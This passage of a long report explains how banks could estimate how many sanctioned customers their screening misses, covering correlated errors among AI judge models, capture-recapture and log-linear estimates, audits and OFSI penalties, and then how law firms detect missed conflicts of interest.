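The correlation between judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent votes.

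*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. It used ten judges built from five small open models, and three of the strongest models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of models and prompts.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
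|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three strong models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three strong models were each right 91% to 93% of the time. If two models each err on 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both err on 0.64% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both err on about 4.8%, so the second model repeats roughly six in ten of the first one's errors. A bank that bought its two matchers from different AI companies could still have many shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same one.

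They found far less correlation, 0.07, between strong models and small open ones. This matters for capture-recapture, where the second system has to be different from the first but doesn't have to be good. If a poor second system found only 40 listed customers at the example bank, 32 of them also found by the first, the estimated total would still be 100. The price is a wider range, from about 92 to 121. (The small models in that test were right only about two-thirds of the time on a choice between two answers, so part of the low correlation may just reflect how erratic they were.)

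It may also be possible to choose models that fail differently without testing them on known matches. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together as computer files. Models whose answers compressed well together also tended to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

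Of these studies, only Shrestha's tested record matching, so the others' figures don't measure how much two screening systems' misses overlap. Still, they make it a poor default to assume that the systems' misses are independent.

### Two models at OpenSanctions

OpenSanctions uses an analyst model and a reviewing model to judge whether to merge list entries, and the reviewing model looks like a second search. In one case, the analyst model proposed merging two records of Chinese politicians with the same name and birth month. The reviewing model objected because one record listed a national legislator for Ningxia and the other a member of the Gansu delegation. Delegates represent a specific province, so the pair went to a human reviewer.

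The arrangement catches errors that only one model makes. If both make the same error, nobody looks at the pair. OpenSanctions reports that language models have struggled with the idea that a defence minister can later become prime minister, because the jobs are so different. If both models reject a true match for this reason, the match is missed. The models also work from the same written notes about each source, so a mistake in the notes could mislead both.

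The reviewing model also can't find anyone the first process failed to consider, because both models receive only pairs that the same name-matching software has already proposed. OpenSanctions says it doesn't trust either model alone, and it doesn't present their agreement as an error rate. Its staff could estimate an error rate by judging a random sample of the pairs on which the models agreed. A bank that copied the arrangement to clear alerts would need to do the same.

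### Comparing like with like

One way to improve the estimate is to calculate it separately for each kind of name and add up the results, as in the example with 60 easy names and 40 difficult ones. This removes the error caused by differences between groups, but not the error caused by differences within a group. It also doesn't help when neither system finds anyone in a group. If both systems miss every customer whose name was transliterated twice, for example, that group adds zero to the estimated total.

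Das and colleagues developed an estimator that can account for many characteristics of names and customer files at once, such as the original script, the nationality and whether the birth date is complete. For customers with a given set of characteristics, it uses three probabilities, which are the chances that a customer found by at least one system was found by the first, by the second, and by both. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the factor by which to scale up the number of customers found. At the example bank with 56 matches in common, the two systems together found 94 customers, so the factor is (80/94 × 70/94) / (56/94), or 1.064, and the estimated total is 100.

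With many characteristics, software has to estimate these probabilities, and it will get them somewhat wrong. The estimator is "doubly robust", meaning it combines them so that errors in one partly cancel out if the others are accurate. Das and colleagues used it to estimate the number of people killed or disappeared in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000, and *drpop* (2021) provides it as free software. A bank with 94 confirmed matches has far too few for this to work with more than a handful of characteristics. A regulator that pooled matches from many banks might have enough.

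Both repairs require the systems to be independent of each other among customers with the same recorded characteristics. Kohli's results suggest this condition can fail badly. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much 100 people had disagreed about each one, which is a good measure of difficulty. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the model panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. The models shared errors mostly for reasons the grouping did not capture.

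### Adding a third search

With three searches, the bank can measure some of the dependence between them. Suppose the first two systems share 66 matches and both miss 16 people, and a third search finds half of the listed customers, regardless of which of the other systems, if any, found them.

| Found by | Customers |
|---|---|
| All three | 33 |
| First and second only | 33 |
| First and third only | 7 |
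| Second and third only | 2 |
| First only | 7 |
| Second only | 2 |
| Third only | 8 |
| None (hidden from the bank) | 8 |

Statisticians usually analyse such counts with a log-linear model. It treats the logarithm of each count as a sum of terms, one for each search, one for each pair of searches and one for all three together. The bank sees only seven counts and so can estimate only seven terms besides the hidden one. The usual solution is to set the term for all three to zero. In practice, this means assuming that the first two systems depend on each other equally strongly among the customers the third search found and among those it missed. The number of hidden customers is then

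(all three × first only × second only × third only) / (product of the three "two only" counts)

In this example, the estimate is (33 × 7 × 2 × 8) / (33 × 7 × 2) = 8, which is correct. The total is 92 + 8 = 100, and the bank gets the correct false-negative rate of 20% even though its first two systems miss many of the same matches.

This result could easily change because some of the counts are small. If the third search had found 3 rather than 2 of the 4 customers that the second system had found and the first had missed, the estimate of hidden customers would fall from 8 to about 3, and the false-negative rate to 15%. If it had found 1 of the 4, the estimate would be 24 and the rate 31%. Analysts often drop some of the pair terms to get steadier answers, but this assumes that those searches are independent, which is the assumption the third search was meant to avoid.

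A blind spot shared by all three searches is worse. Suppose 10 of the 16 customers missed by both systems have such badly recorded details that no search could find them, and the third search finds 3 of the other 6. The model then estimates 3 hidden customers instead of 13 and puts the total at 90. This error can't be detected from the counts. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every such model has this limitation, however many lists there are. Two models can fit the observed counts identically but give totals that differ by any amount, because they make different assumptions about the people nobody found. The paper concludes that researchers should not publish an estimate if they cannot justify any assumption for their data.

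### A lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao developed a method that needs a weaker assumption. It allows for some people being harder to find than others, in unknown ways, and gives a minimum for the number that every search missed. It uses f₁, the number of people found exactly once, and f₂, the number found exactly twice. A large f₁ suggests that many more people were missed. With three searches, the minimum is f₁² / (3 × f₂).

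In the table above, 17 customers were found once and 42 twice, so at least 17² / 126, or 2.3, are hidden. The total is therefore at least about 94, and the first system's false-negative rate is at least 15%. The real figures are 100 and 20%, so the bound holds but isn't tight. It assumes that the searches are about equally strong and that they miss the same people only because some people are harder to find. If the searches differ a lot in strength, the bound can be slightly too high. Like the log-linear model, it gives no maximum, so it can reveal a high false-negative rate but can't rule one out.

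### When no reviewer has confirmed the matches

Latent-class models try to do without the reviewers who confirm each match in capture-recapture. Medical researchers use these models to evaluate several diagnostic tests when none is definitive. The model assumes that each record has a hidden class, match or non-match, and that the systems err independently within each class. This is the Fellegi-Sunter model with matching systems in place of fields, so it needs at least three systems, just as Fellegi-Sunter needs at least three fields.

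If the systems make the same errors, the model treats their agreement as correct. Suppose three systems all flag the same 300 innocent customers, who share a name and birth year with listed people, and all miss the same 16 customers who are listed. The model would count most of the 300 as true matches and the 16 as non-matches. Reviewing the alerts would correct the first error but not the second. Kohli tried the best-known model of this type, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, along with votes weighted by each judge's accuracy. These methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost through shared errors, even when given the correct answers.

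### Giving a range

If the bank cannot justify independence, it can state how much dependence it considers possible and report the resulting range of estimates. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to estimate the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels from three surveys that might have reached the same people.

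With two searches, the odds ratio measures the dependence. It is the odds that the second system finds a customer whom the first found, divided by the odds that it finds a customer whom the first missed. An odds ratio of 1 means that the systems are independent, and a higher one means that they share misses. The number of customers missed by both is the odds ratio × (first only × second only) / both. For the example bank with 66 matches in common, this gives:

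| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Estimated total | First system's false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 85 | 6% |
| 5 | 4 | 88 | 9% |
| 10 | 8 | 92 | 14% |
| 19 | 16 | 100 | 20% |

All four rows fit the bank's data perfectly. Shrestha's two product matchers had an odds ratio of about 10, so a bank that relied on that study might report a range of 6% to 14%. The true rate would lie outside that range, because the two systems in this example are more alike than Shrestha's. The range is reliable only if the bank's upper limit on the odds ratio is high enough. Chance also adds uncertainty to each row.

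Planted names can help with that limit. Suppose the bank runs the same 200 planted names through both systems, and 132 are found by both, 28 by only the first, 8 by only the second and 32 by neither. The odds ratio is then 132 × 32 / (28 × 8), or about 19. Applying that ratio to real customers would require planted names that are as hard to match as theirs, and in that case the bank could simply use the first system's recall on the same test, 80%. The ratio is more useful as a warning, because a value of 19 on almost any reasonable set of names is a good reason not to publish an estimate that assumes 1.

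### When the overlap contains errors

Within one bank, the customer number shows whether both systems found the same person. A regulator comparing two banks' matches, or a bank comparing its own with an outside investigator's, would have to match people across the two lists by name and birth date, which is the same task whose errors it is trying to measure. Suppose the example bank's two searches both found 56 of the same people, but staff recognise only 52 of them as the same. The estimated total rises from 100 to 108, and the first system's estimated false-negative rate rises from 20% to 26%. Wrongly treating two people as one lowers both estimates.

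Statistics Canada has this problem when it estimates how many people a census or an administrative file has missed. Dasylva and colleagues avoid clerical review by counting each record's neighbours, or lookalikes, on the other list. If the linking rule is loose enough to catch nearly every true partner, the average number of true partners per record equals the share of people the other list covers. If the rule has to be stricter, they apply several rules at once, such as "same surname and birth month but different day", and assume that errors occur together only in limited ways.

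They tested this on simulated populations of 100,000 people with two lists that each covered 90%. The table shows the relative error in the average estimate of that coverage.

| Method | Errors in name and date independent | Errors occur together | Errors occur together, and linking rule misses 0.4% of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore linkage errors | −5.5% | −5.0% | −4.3% |
| Model that assumes independent errors | −0.03% | −7.8% | −3.5% |
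| Count lookalikes, one loose rule | −0.003% | −0.004% | −0.4% |
| Count lookalikes, several rules | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

A 5% underestimate of coverage turns 90% into 85.5%, which raises the estimated share of people missing from 10% to 14.5%. The model in the second row comes from *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019). It also avoids individual link decisions, but it requires errors in the fields to be independent. Two older methods that relied on clerical review of 1,000 pairs were off by about 1% to 2% on average, and their results varied much more between simulations.

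The method of Dasylva and colleagues could stop linkage errors from distorting a comparison between two banks' matches. It keeps the other assumptions of capture-recapture, so it would not correct for listed people whom both banks' systems tend to miss.

### Which second searches could a bank use?

Another vendor's software is the most straightforward choice, because it can search every customer. For a meaningful comparison, the bank has to run it on the whole customer file rather than on the pairs that its own candidate search proposed, and the vendor should get its list data from a different supplier. The file has to include customers the first system has already caught. If staff leave them out to save work, there is no overlap to count.

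Screening against a different list can also serve as a second search. At Bank of Scotland, the system that looked for politically exposed persons raised an alert on the listed customer whom sanctions screening had missed. That alert proves a miss but gives no miss rate. To estimate one, the bank would have to check all its politically exposed customers against the sanctions list. Suppose the example bank did this and found 30 listed customers, 27 of whom its sanctions system had flagged. The system's recall among politically exposed customers would be 90%. It flagged only 53 of the other 70 listed customers, or 76%, but the bank has no way to know this. Recall is probably higher for politically exposed people because the spellings of famous people's names are well documented.

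OFSI faulted the bank for not using all the information it held, including the passport spelling, in its sanctions screening. Copying such spellings from one system to the other is good practice because it catches more people. But it also makes the two searches more alike, so their overlap becomes a less reliable guide to what both have missed. A bank can avoid this problem by comparing the two searches' results before it copies the spellings.

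News searches don't depend on any sanctions list, but they mostly find prominent people. They also have to be run separately from the first system. Bank of Scotland's staff looked at news coverage only because of the alert about a politically exposed person, so the alert and the news search count as one search.

The banks on the other side of customers' payments also screen names, and sometimes they block a payment that the customer's own bank let through. They may use different software and lists, but they see the name as the customer's bank wrote it, including any spelling mistakes. A more basic problem is that when a bank finds a listed customer, it freezes the account, so the customer makes no more payments for other banks to catch. The other banks' alerts will therefore be almost entirely for people the first bank missed. With so little overlap, the formula would give an enormous total,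 or no estimate if there is no overlap at all. These alerts are useful proof of individual misses, but a bank can't calculate a miss rate from them unless it compares only payments made before any freeze.

Checking a random sample of list entries is the only second search that is independent by design, because the first system's weaknesses can't affect which entries staff pick. But if staff use the first system's search tool to look for those people among the customers, the check will have the same blind spots.

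## What do banks audit, and does it yield an error rate?

Banks check their sanctions screening in several ways, and some of the checks give exact figures, such as the share of the sanctions list that loaded correctly. Together these figures cover most stages of screening, but they don't include the share of listed customers whose names the software fails to match. The main rules and standards don't require a bank to know that share.

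### What the rules and standards require

OFAC's 2019 framework for sanctions compliance has five parts: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. New York's Part 504 rule, in force since 2017, is more specific. Banks that the state supervises must test their filtering systems from end to end, including the matching logic and threshold settings, and the board or a senior officer must certify each year that the bank complies. The certificate concerns the programme, so a director can sign it without knowing how many matches the bank missed.

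In November 2024 the European Banking Authority issued two sets of guidelines on sanctions, which the EU calls "restrictive measures". The guidelines apply from 30 December 2025 and require banks to assess their exposure to sanctions, set up screening suited to that exposure and check that the screening works.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. It divided model validation into three tasks: checking that the design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its output with actual outcomes. The third task works well for a model that predicts loan defaults, because every borrower eventually repays or doesn't. But when the software clears a listed customer, usually no later event reveals the mistake, so the bank has nothing to compare the output with.

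The Wolfsberg Group is the most explicit about the limits of screening, which it says "can never detect every possible sanctions risk". It expects a bank to document how it configured its system, what the system can't detect, and why. Independent testers then check that the system raises the alerts it should, and the compliance team decides whether to fix any weakness or accept the risk. A bank can therefore follow the guidance while knowingly leaving some names unmatched. The statistics the group suggests for managers are counts of alerts by list, country and business line, and any unintended gaps in the data or lists.

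Hong Kong's regulator, the HKMA, summarized its March 2026 screening review in the slides for its *Panel Discussion*. It expects regular reports to senior managers on system performance, testing by independent people with the right expertise, and more frequent testing where the risk is higher. According to AML Analytics, which sells such tests, the HKMA wants them done at least once a year and may ask to see the results. The controls should be "explainable, effective and efficient".

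None of these standards sets a maximum miss rate or prescribes a way to estimate one.

### What each check can find

| Check | Misses it can reveal | Figure it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| List completeness | Customers whose list entry loaded late, wrongly or not at all | Share of list entries the matcher can use |
| Threshold tuning | Matches that scored just below the threshold or fell under an exclusion rule | A minimum number of misses |
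| Quality review of closed alerts | True matches that analysts cleared | Share of closed alerts that analysts got wrong |
| Independent validation | Kinds of name the software can't match | Recall on planted names |
| Internal audit | Customers and payments that never reached the screening system | Share of records screened |
| Look-back | Past matches that a different search would catch | A minimum number of past misses, or a rate if the bank picks cases at random |

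**List completeness.** Staff compare the official list with the copy inside the screening system. Counting the entries isn't enough, because an entry can load with its data in the wrong fields. The FCA found software that put titles into the name fields when loading the UK list, and vendor lists with errors or omissions. A better check, which requires no sampling, is to run every entry through the system as if it were a customer's name. If 300 of the example bank's 15,000 entries raise no alert, the matcher can't use 2% of the list, and the bank will probably miss any customer in that 2%. In the FCA's proactive work, 76% of firms screened names daily. At the others, a newly listed customer could go unnoticed for longer.

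In threshold tuning, staff adjust how similar two names must be to raise an alert. They may also review pairs just below the threshold, and the true matches they find there give a minimum number of misses. Tuning also includes rules that leave out some records. The Wolfsberg Group allows a bank to omit low-risk parties, screen against only the lists relevant to a country, and suppress common false alarms, as long as it documents its reasons.

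The FCA found that firms often hadn't done this. Some firms or their vendors had excluded whole categories of names, such as one-word names, and couldn't show that anyone had recently reviewed the decision or that senior managers had overseen it. Others relied on the vendor's original settings without reassessing them. In several cases, a firm needed its vendor to explain why the FCA's test names had raised no alert.

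As with suppression rules, a bank can count these misses by switching off the exclusion in a test copy, but only if it knows the rule exists. If a bank needs its vendor to explain one missed name, it also can't tell whether it has missed one person or everyone with that kind of name.

**Quality review of closed alerts.** A second person rechecks some of the alerts that analysts closed as false. If the example bank's analysts wrongly cleared 4 of the 80 true matches that the system flagged, 4 of the bank's 4,924 closed alerts would be wrong. A reviewer who rechecked a random 5% would miss all four 81% of the time. The reviewer would have to recheck about 2,600 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting known matches in the analysts' queue takes far less work.

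A quality review can also measure delay, because an alert about a listed customer is of little use until someone acts on it. About 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolved name alerts within one working day on average, and over a quarter took three to five days. Some couldn't say how long they took.

In independent validation, people who didn't build or tune the system test it, usually with planted names. The Wolfsberg Group accepts testers from internal audit, a separate group within compliance or an outside firm. Independent validation is the only routine check that measures name matching, and its result depends on which names the testers choose.

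**Internal audit.** Auditors check whether staff followed the bank's procedures. They can also compare the number of records in the customer and payment systems with the number that reached screening. If the example bank has 1,000,000 customers and the screening system received 990,000, coverage is 99%. Comparing these totals daily would probably have exposed the broken data feed at the wholesale bank in the FCA's review.

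The Wolfsberg Group recommends that a bank consider a look-back, a search of past transactions, when it learns that its system has missed something, for example because of a spelling variation. The bank should establish the cause, judge whether it is likely to recur, and consider whether the authorities would want to know about the past transactions. In one FCA case, an alert on a repeat payment led a wholesale bank to search its history, where it found an earlier, similar payment that had passed screening. These searches find more instances of a known fault. The FCA also lists as good practice running a look-back without any known or suspected breach, to test whether a firm's controls work.

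A look-back of that kind could give a miss rate if the bank designed it for that purpose. The bank would have to randomly sample past customers or payments, check them with a method other than the system under test, and include the matches it caught at the time. It would also need the sanctions list as it stood on each date, because a payment in April was not a miss if governments first listed the customer in June.

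### Putting the figures together

The success rates of all these stages multiply, as those of the candidate search and the AI matcher do. Suppose the example bank's audits show that 99% of customers reached screening, the matcher could use 98% of list entries, and analysts recognised 95% of the true matches they saw. If the software matched 80% of listed customers' names, the whole process would catch

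0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 74%

and miss 26%. The first two figures come from simple counts, and the bank can measure the last with planted cases.

The 80% is different, because the bank knows it only if it knows how its listed customers' names are spelled. The planted test at the example bank put recall at 95% for exact names and 57.5% for altered ones. The whole process therefore misses between 12% of listed customers, if all their names are exact, and 47%, if all are altered. Even if every other stage were perfect, the range would be 5% to 42.5%. A bank that improves its list checks and audits will therefore miss fewer people, but its estimate of the miss rate will hardly improve.

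### AI that closes alerts

Banks have started to use AI to judge alerts as well as to raise them. At an HKMA workshop, a Hong Kong digital bank formerly called Airstar showed a tool that compares a customer's file with a watchlist entry, weighing identity details, occupation and negative news to judge whether they match. The bank says the tool makes reviews faster and more accurate, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨象象銀行展示智能名單篩查方案*, a Chinese-language news report that gives no error figures. In monitoring for suspicious payments, the AI's preliminary assessment replaces levels of initial review that staff used to do by hand, as HKMA (2024) explained.

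In slides for its March 2026 review, the HKMA calls for transparent, explainable logic and quality checks in AI sanctions screening. Its *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (June 2026) mostly concerns money laundering but applies to any AI that influences decisions. Banks must be able to explain how their models work, how they validate the results, and how they manage bias, over-reliance and drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). The HKMA also reports, without giving a source, that more than half of financial institutions use AI in their risk functions but fewer than a third have fully integrated oversight of models across business, compliance and audit teams.

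Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, said in 2026 that AI now sometimes makes decisions, and that the HKMA would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine caused a problem (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026).

The effect on missed matches depends on where the bank puts the AI. Suppose the example bank keeps its search and matcher unchanged and has an AI close 4,000 of the 5,000 alerts, including 2 that were true matches. Analysts would read only the other 1,000 alerts, and nobody would notice the two missed matches. Reviewers would have to recheck about 3,100 of the closed alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, which would use up most of the time the AI had saved.

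The bank could instead use the AI to search much more broadly. Suppose it loosens the candidate search until it passes on 50,000 customers, including 99 of the 100 listed ones, and has the AI review them all. The AI closes 45,000 cases, 19 of them wrongly, and sends 5,000 to analysts, including 80 true matches. The miss rate is still 20%, but 19 of the 20 misses are now among the 45,000 closed cases, and only one is among the 950,000 customers the AI never reviewed. Finding at least one of the 19 with 95% probability takes about 6,600 checks, or 1,100 hours, compared with 138,000 checks and 23,000 hours when the misses were spread over all 995,000 cleared customers. Reviewers could even check all 45,000 closed cases in 7,500 hours. If they made no mistakes, they would find all 19 misses and could conclude that the miss rate is at least 19%.

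A closed case can also contain the AI's reasons, which show reviewers where to look. In Huyut's test, a Qwen model cleared 17 listed people against its own assessment, and a simple program that compared each assessment with the bank's policy would have picked them out. The DeepSeek model erred mostly over birth dates, so its reviewers should sample heavily from cases it closed because of a date. The bank has to save each verdict with its reasons, the model version and the list entry as it stood that day. Reviewers should also judge the case before they see the AI's verdict, or they may simply agree with it.

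### Estimating misses from past alerts

In *Laundromats*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, van de Pol (2023) tried to train software on reviewed alerts and use it to estimate how many cases Dutch banks' systems for detecting money laundering had missed. These systems apply fixed rules to payments, such as flagging those above a certain amount, so they look for patterns of behaviour rather than names. The statistical problem is the same as in name matching, though, because people review only what the system flags.

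The thesis used two artificial sets of 180 million transactions each, one with more money laundering than the other, so the right answers were known. Van de Pol trained eight types of classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) on the flagged transactions and used them to predict the share of money laundering that the rules had missed.

The predicted false-negative rates ranged from 15.6% to 64.9%, all below the real rates, which ranged from 72.9% to 98.8%. For every 100 cases the rules found, the predictions implied between 18 and 185 missed cases, while the real number was between 269 and about 8,200. The classifiers did worst when money laundering was rare and when they had data from only one institution.

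Training on alerts lowers the estimate because all the examples come from cases the old system could detect. If the rules flag only large payments, a classifier trained on the alerts learns to distinguish suspicious large payments from innocent ones, but its training data includes no criminals who keep their payments small. A name-matching model trained on a bank's alerts would have a similar gap, and it may learn that a very different spelling means a different person.

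A stronger system can at least show that an older one missed cases. The HKMA's June report describes a global bank that replaced rule-based monitoring with AI, cut false alarms by 60% and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. If both systems looked at the same customers over the same period, the old rules missed at least 50% to 75% of the suspicious activity. The HKMA doesn't say whether they did, and suspicious activity isn't confirmed crime. The report presents these results as gains and doesn't give a miss rate for either system.

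### Why banks seldom publish a miss rate

The most obvious reason is that checking a sample large enough to be informative about the example bank would take years of staff time. Routine reports can't be used to estimate missed matches either. The FCA found that firms commonly tell senior managers how many true matches and false alarms they had, which is enough to calculate precision but not recall.

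Finding a missed match also creates legal risk for a bank. For breaches since 15 June 2022, OFSI can fine a firm without showing that the firm knew or had reason to suspect it was breaking sanctions, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (updated February 2026). OFSI only has to show that a breach was more likely than not. Banks must also report suspected breaches, so if reviewers check a sample and find three listed customers whose payments the bank processed, the bank must report all three.

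An estimate of further misses could count against the bank. If the three misses found imply 22 in total, the bank has a document showing that it was probably serving 19 other listed people whom it couldn't name. OFSI still considers what a firm knew, or should have known, when it decides how serious a breach was. Refusing to look could also count against the bank, because OFSI considers neglect and "wilful ignorance" too.

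OFSI now takes up to 30% off a penalty for voluntary disclosure and co-operation, down from the 50% Bank of Scotland got under the earlier rules. A firm that settles gets another 20% off, and one that gives OFSI a full account of the case early can get up to another 20% off. OFSI adds the discounts together.

Suppose a hidden breach would lead to a baseline penalty of £400,000. If the bank finds the breach, reports it and settles, the bank pays £200,000. If the bank never looks and OFSI finds the breach anyway, the bank settles and pays £320,000. On penalties alone, looking for the breach saves money only if OFSI has more than a 62.5% chance of finding it without help. For a customer like Abdurrahman Haddad, that chance is probably much lower.

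This calculation leaves out some good reasons to look for misses. A miss that continues for years becomes a series of breaches, which OFSI treats more severely, while a firm that reports a small breach may get only a private warning. OFSI also considers whether the firm's controls were reasonable for its risks. For a breach of medium severity, OFSI usually publishes the case without a fine if the firm's conduct was good, and usually imposes a fine if it was neutral. A bank that had measured its misses and fixed the causes would have a better claim to good conduct than one that had only counted alerts.

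### Should regulators require one?

A bank that reports a 20% miss rate looks worse than a competitor that never checked, which is one of the strongest reasons for not measuring. Requiring every large bank to run the same test would remove that reason and let supervisors find the weakest systems before a listed customer exposed them. Supervisors in several countries already run tests with planted records and send banks their scores privately.

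There are good arguments against requiring a single miss rate. The example bank's planted test gives a rate of 9% or 20% depending on the assumed mix of names, so a bank could choose the mix that gives the lower rate. It could also get a rate of zero by flagging every customer, so the rate would mean little without the number of alerts. A small firm with no listed customers has no miss rate to report. Publishing scores for each kind of name would show listed people which spellings get through. Regulators may also fear that an official target of, say, 5% would look like permission to miss one listed customer in twenty, which is hard to reconcile with strict liability.

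Most of these objections are weaker if large banks report the separate figures to their supervisor in confidence. A bank could report its coverage, the share of the list its matcher can use, its recall on each kind of name in a set the supervisor chose, and how many closed alerts it rechecked and the errors it found. The supervisor could then apply the same assumed mix of names to every bank. The resulting recall estimate would still be too high if listed customers' names were harder to match than any in the test, which only checks on real cleared customers could show.

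A regulator would also have to decide how to treat the breaches these checks uncover. OFSI doesn't count a disclosure as voluntary if OFSI requested the information or a separate regulatory investigation prompted the disclosure. Breaches that a firm has to report by law can still earn the discount on fines for voluntary disclosure, but it is unclear whether a breach found in a compulsory error-rate test would. If it didn't, a bank that found three listed customers in a required sample would pay a larger fine than a bank that found the same three by accident and disclosed them.

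## Can a law firm count the conflicts it missed?

A law firm can estimate how many conflicts it has missed by re-checking a few hundred of the matters it cleared. (A matter is one piece of work for a client, such as a lawsuit or the sale of a company.) A bank would have to re-check more than a hundred thousand customers to learn as much, because conflicts are far more common among new matters than people on sanctions lists are among bank customers. But some conflicts leave no trace in the firm's records, so searching those records again won't find them.

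### How a conflict check works

When a prospective client gets in touch, the firm asks who else is involved. Glade, which sells conflict-check software, recommends in *Conflict Check Best Practices for Law Firms* (2026) that firms collect full legal names, aliases, trading names, corporate affiliates and opposing parties. Staff search for these names in the firm's records of clients, former clients and their opponents, and put the possible matches in a report. A lawyer uses the report to decide whether the firm can take the matter, needs consent from the affected clients (a waiver), or must refuse.

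The firm should check for conflicts before it hears anything confidential. Bloomberg Government's *Kirkland Should Be DQed Over Conflicts, Says IP Theft Plaintiff* reports a claim by a company called Adaptamed that lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis heard its case, including its view of the damages, before asking whom it wanted to sue. It wanted to sue Commure, a regular Kirkland client. Adaptamed asked the court to bar Kirkland from representing Commure, and Kirkland disputes Adaptamed's account.

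A firm can miss a conflict because nobody matched the names, or because a lawyer saw the match and misjudged it. Sheppard Mullin made the second kind of mistake when it defended a pipe maker, J-M Manufacturing, in a lawsuit brought on behalf of public bodies that included South Tahoe, a California utility district. Its search showed that its employment lawyers had advised South Tahoe, but the firm decided that a general waiver the district had signed years earlier was enough. A better search would not have prevented this mistake. The following year South Tahoe's lawyers objected, and a court disqualified the firm. By the time of the objection, according to PLI (2017), which publishes training material for lawyers, Sheppard Mullin had billed J-M for more than 10,000 hours and the trial was six months away.

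### What the rules require

Most American states base their rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest Current Clients* (2023) lets a firm act despite a conflict between current clients only if the lawyer reasonably expects to serve each client well, the law allows it, the clients aren't suing each other in the same case, and each gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. Rule 1.9 protects former clients, but only when the new matter is the same as the old one or substantially related to it. Rule 1.10 extends most conflicts of one lawyer to the whole firm, so a firm that hires a lawyer also has to search that lawyer's past clients.

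Under a comment on Rule 1.7, reproduced in Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.7*, lawyers should adopt "reasonable procedures, appropriate for the size and type of firm and practice" to search for conflicts. A firm that misses a conflict because it had no such procedures can't use ignorance as an excuse.

In England and Wales, the SRA's codes of conduct bar solicitors from acting when two clients' interests conflict, or when there is a significant risk that they will. With written consent, the codes allow exceptions for clients with a substantially common interest and for clients competing for the same objective, such as rival bidders for a company. A separate rule protects former clients' confidential information. Firms must also have effective systems and controls.

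None of these rules requires a firm to test its conflict search or sets an acceptable miss rate. New York banks have to test their sanctions filters from end to end, but law firms there have no such duty for their conflict searches.

The rules also don't settle which affiliates count. Under another comment on Rule 1.7, quoted in The Professional Lawyer, an ABA publication, a lawyer who represents a company does not necessarily represent its parent or subsidiaries. Some clients still send their law firms long lists of affiliates to treat as clients. The law firm Stinson discusses a shipping company that finds its own lawyers opposing a catering subsidiary it bought a few years ago, and concludes that whether this is a conflict depends on the facts.

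Courts have ruled both ways on whether a firm that has worked for a company can be disqualified from suing its affiliate. In January 2026 a New York judge refused to disqualify the firm Akerman, which had worked for the grocer Fresh Direct and was now suing one of its affiliates. *Motion To Disqualify Counsel Denied For Lack Of Standing And On Merits* (Kissane, Wurtzel and colleagues, 2026) quotes the judge's first reason, that the affiliate itself had never been Akerman's client. Winston & Strawn's *Representation of corporate affiliate may create basis for disqualification* reports that the federal appeals court for patent cases did disqualify lawyers over a corporate affiliate. In that case the companies shared legal departments and infrastructure. Two firms whose searches overlook the same kind of subsidiary may therefore have different numbers of missed conflicts.

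### How missed conflicts have surfaced

A Texas case shows how long a conflict can stay hidden. According to *In re Adeel Zaidi, A.K. Chagla and Prestige Consulting*, an April 2026 decision of the Supreme Court of Texas, a legal assistant worked from 2009 to 2011 for one of the plaintiffs' lawyers in a lawsuit and took part in several hundred confidential communications. She then moved to Hicks Thomas, a firm with no role in the case. In 2016 Hicks Thomas hired Robin Harrison, who represented the defendants. The firm's conflict check on Harrison did not flag this lawsuit because the firm kept no record of the assistant's earlier work.

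Between 2017 and 2022 she helped Harrison with the lawsuit thirteen times, when his usual assistant was unavailable. Two electronic filing notices in March 2022 showed her name to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Nobody reacted until January 2023, when a representative of one of the plaintiffs recognised it. The trial court disqualified Hicks Thomas, and the Supreme Court left that order in place, although it had no reason to doubt Harrison's testimony that she had disclosed nothing. The firm might have avoided this if it had instructed her, at any time before 2017, not to work on her old cases. If someone else had filed those two documents, the conflict might never have been discovered.

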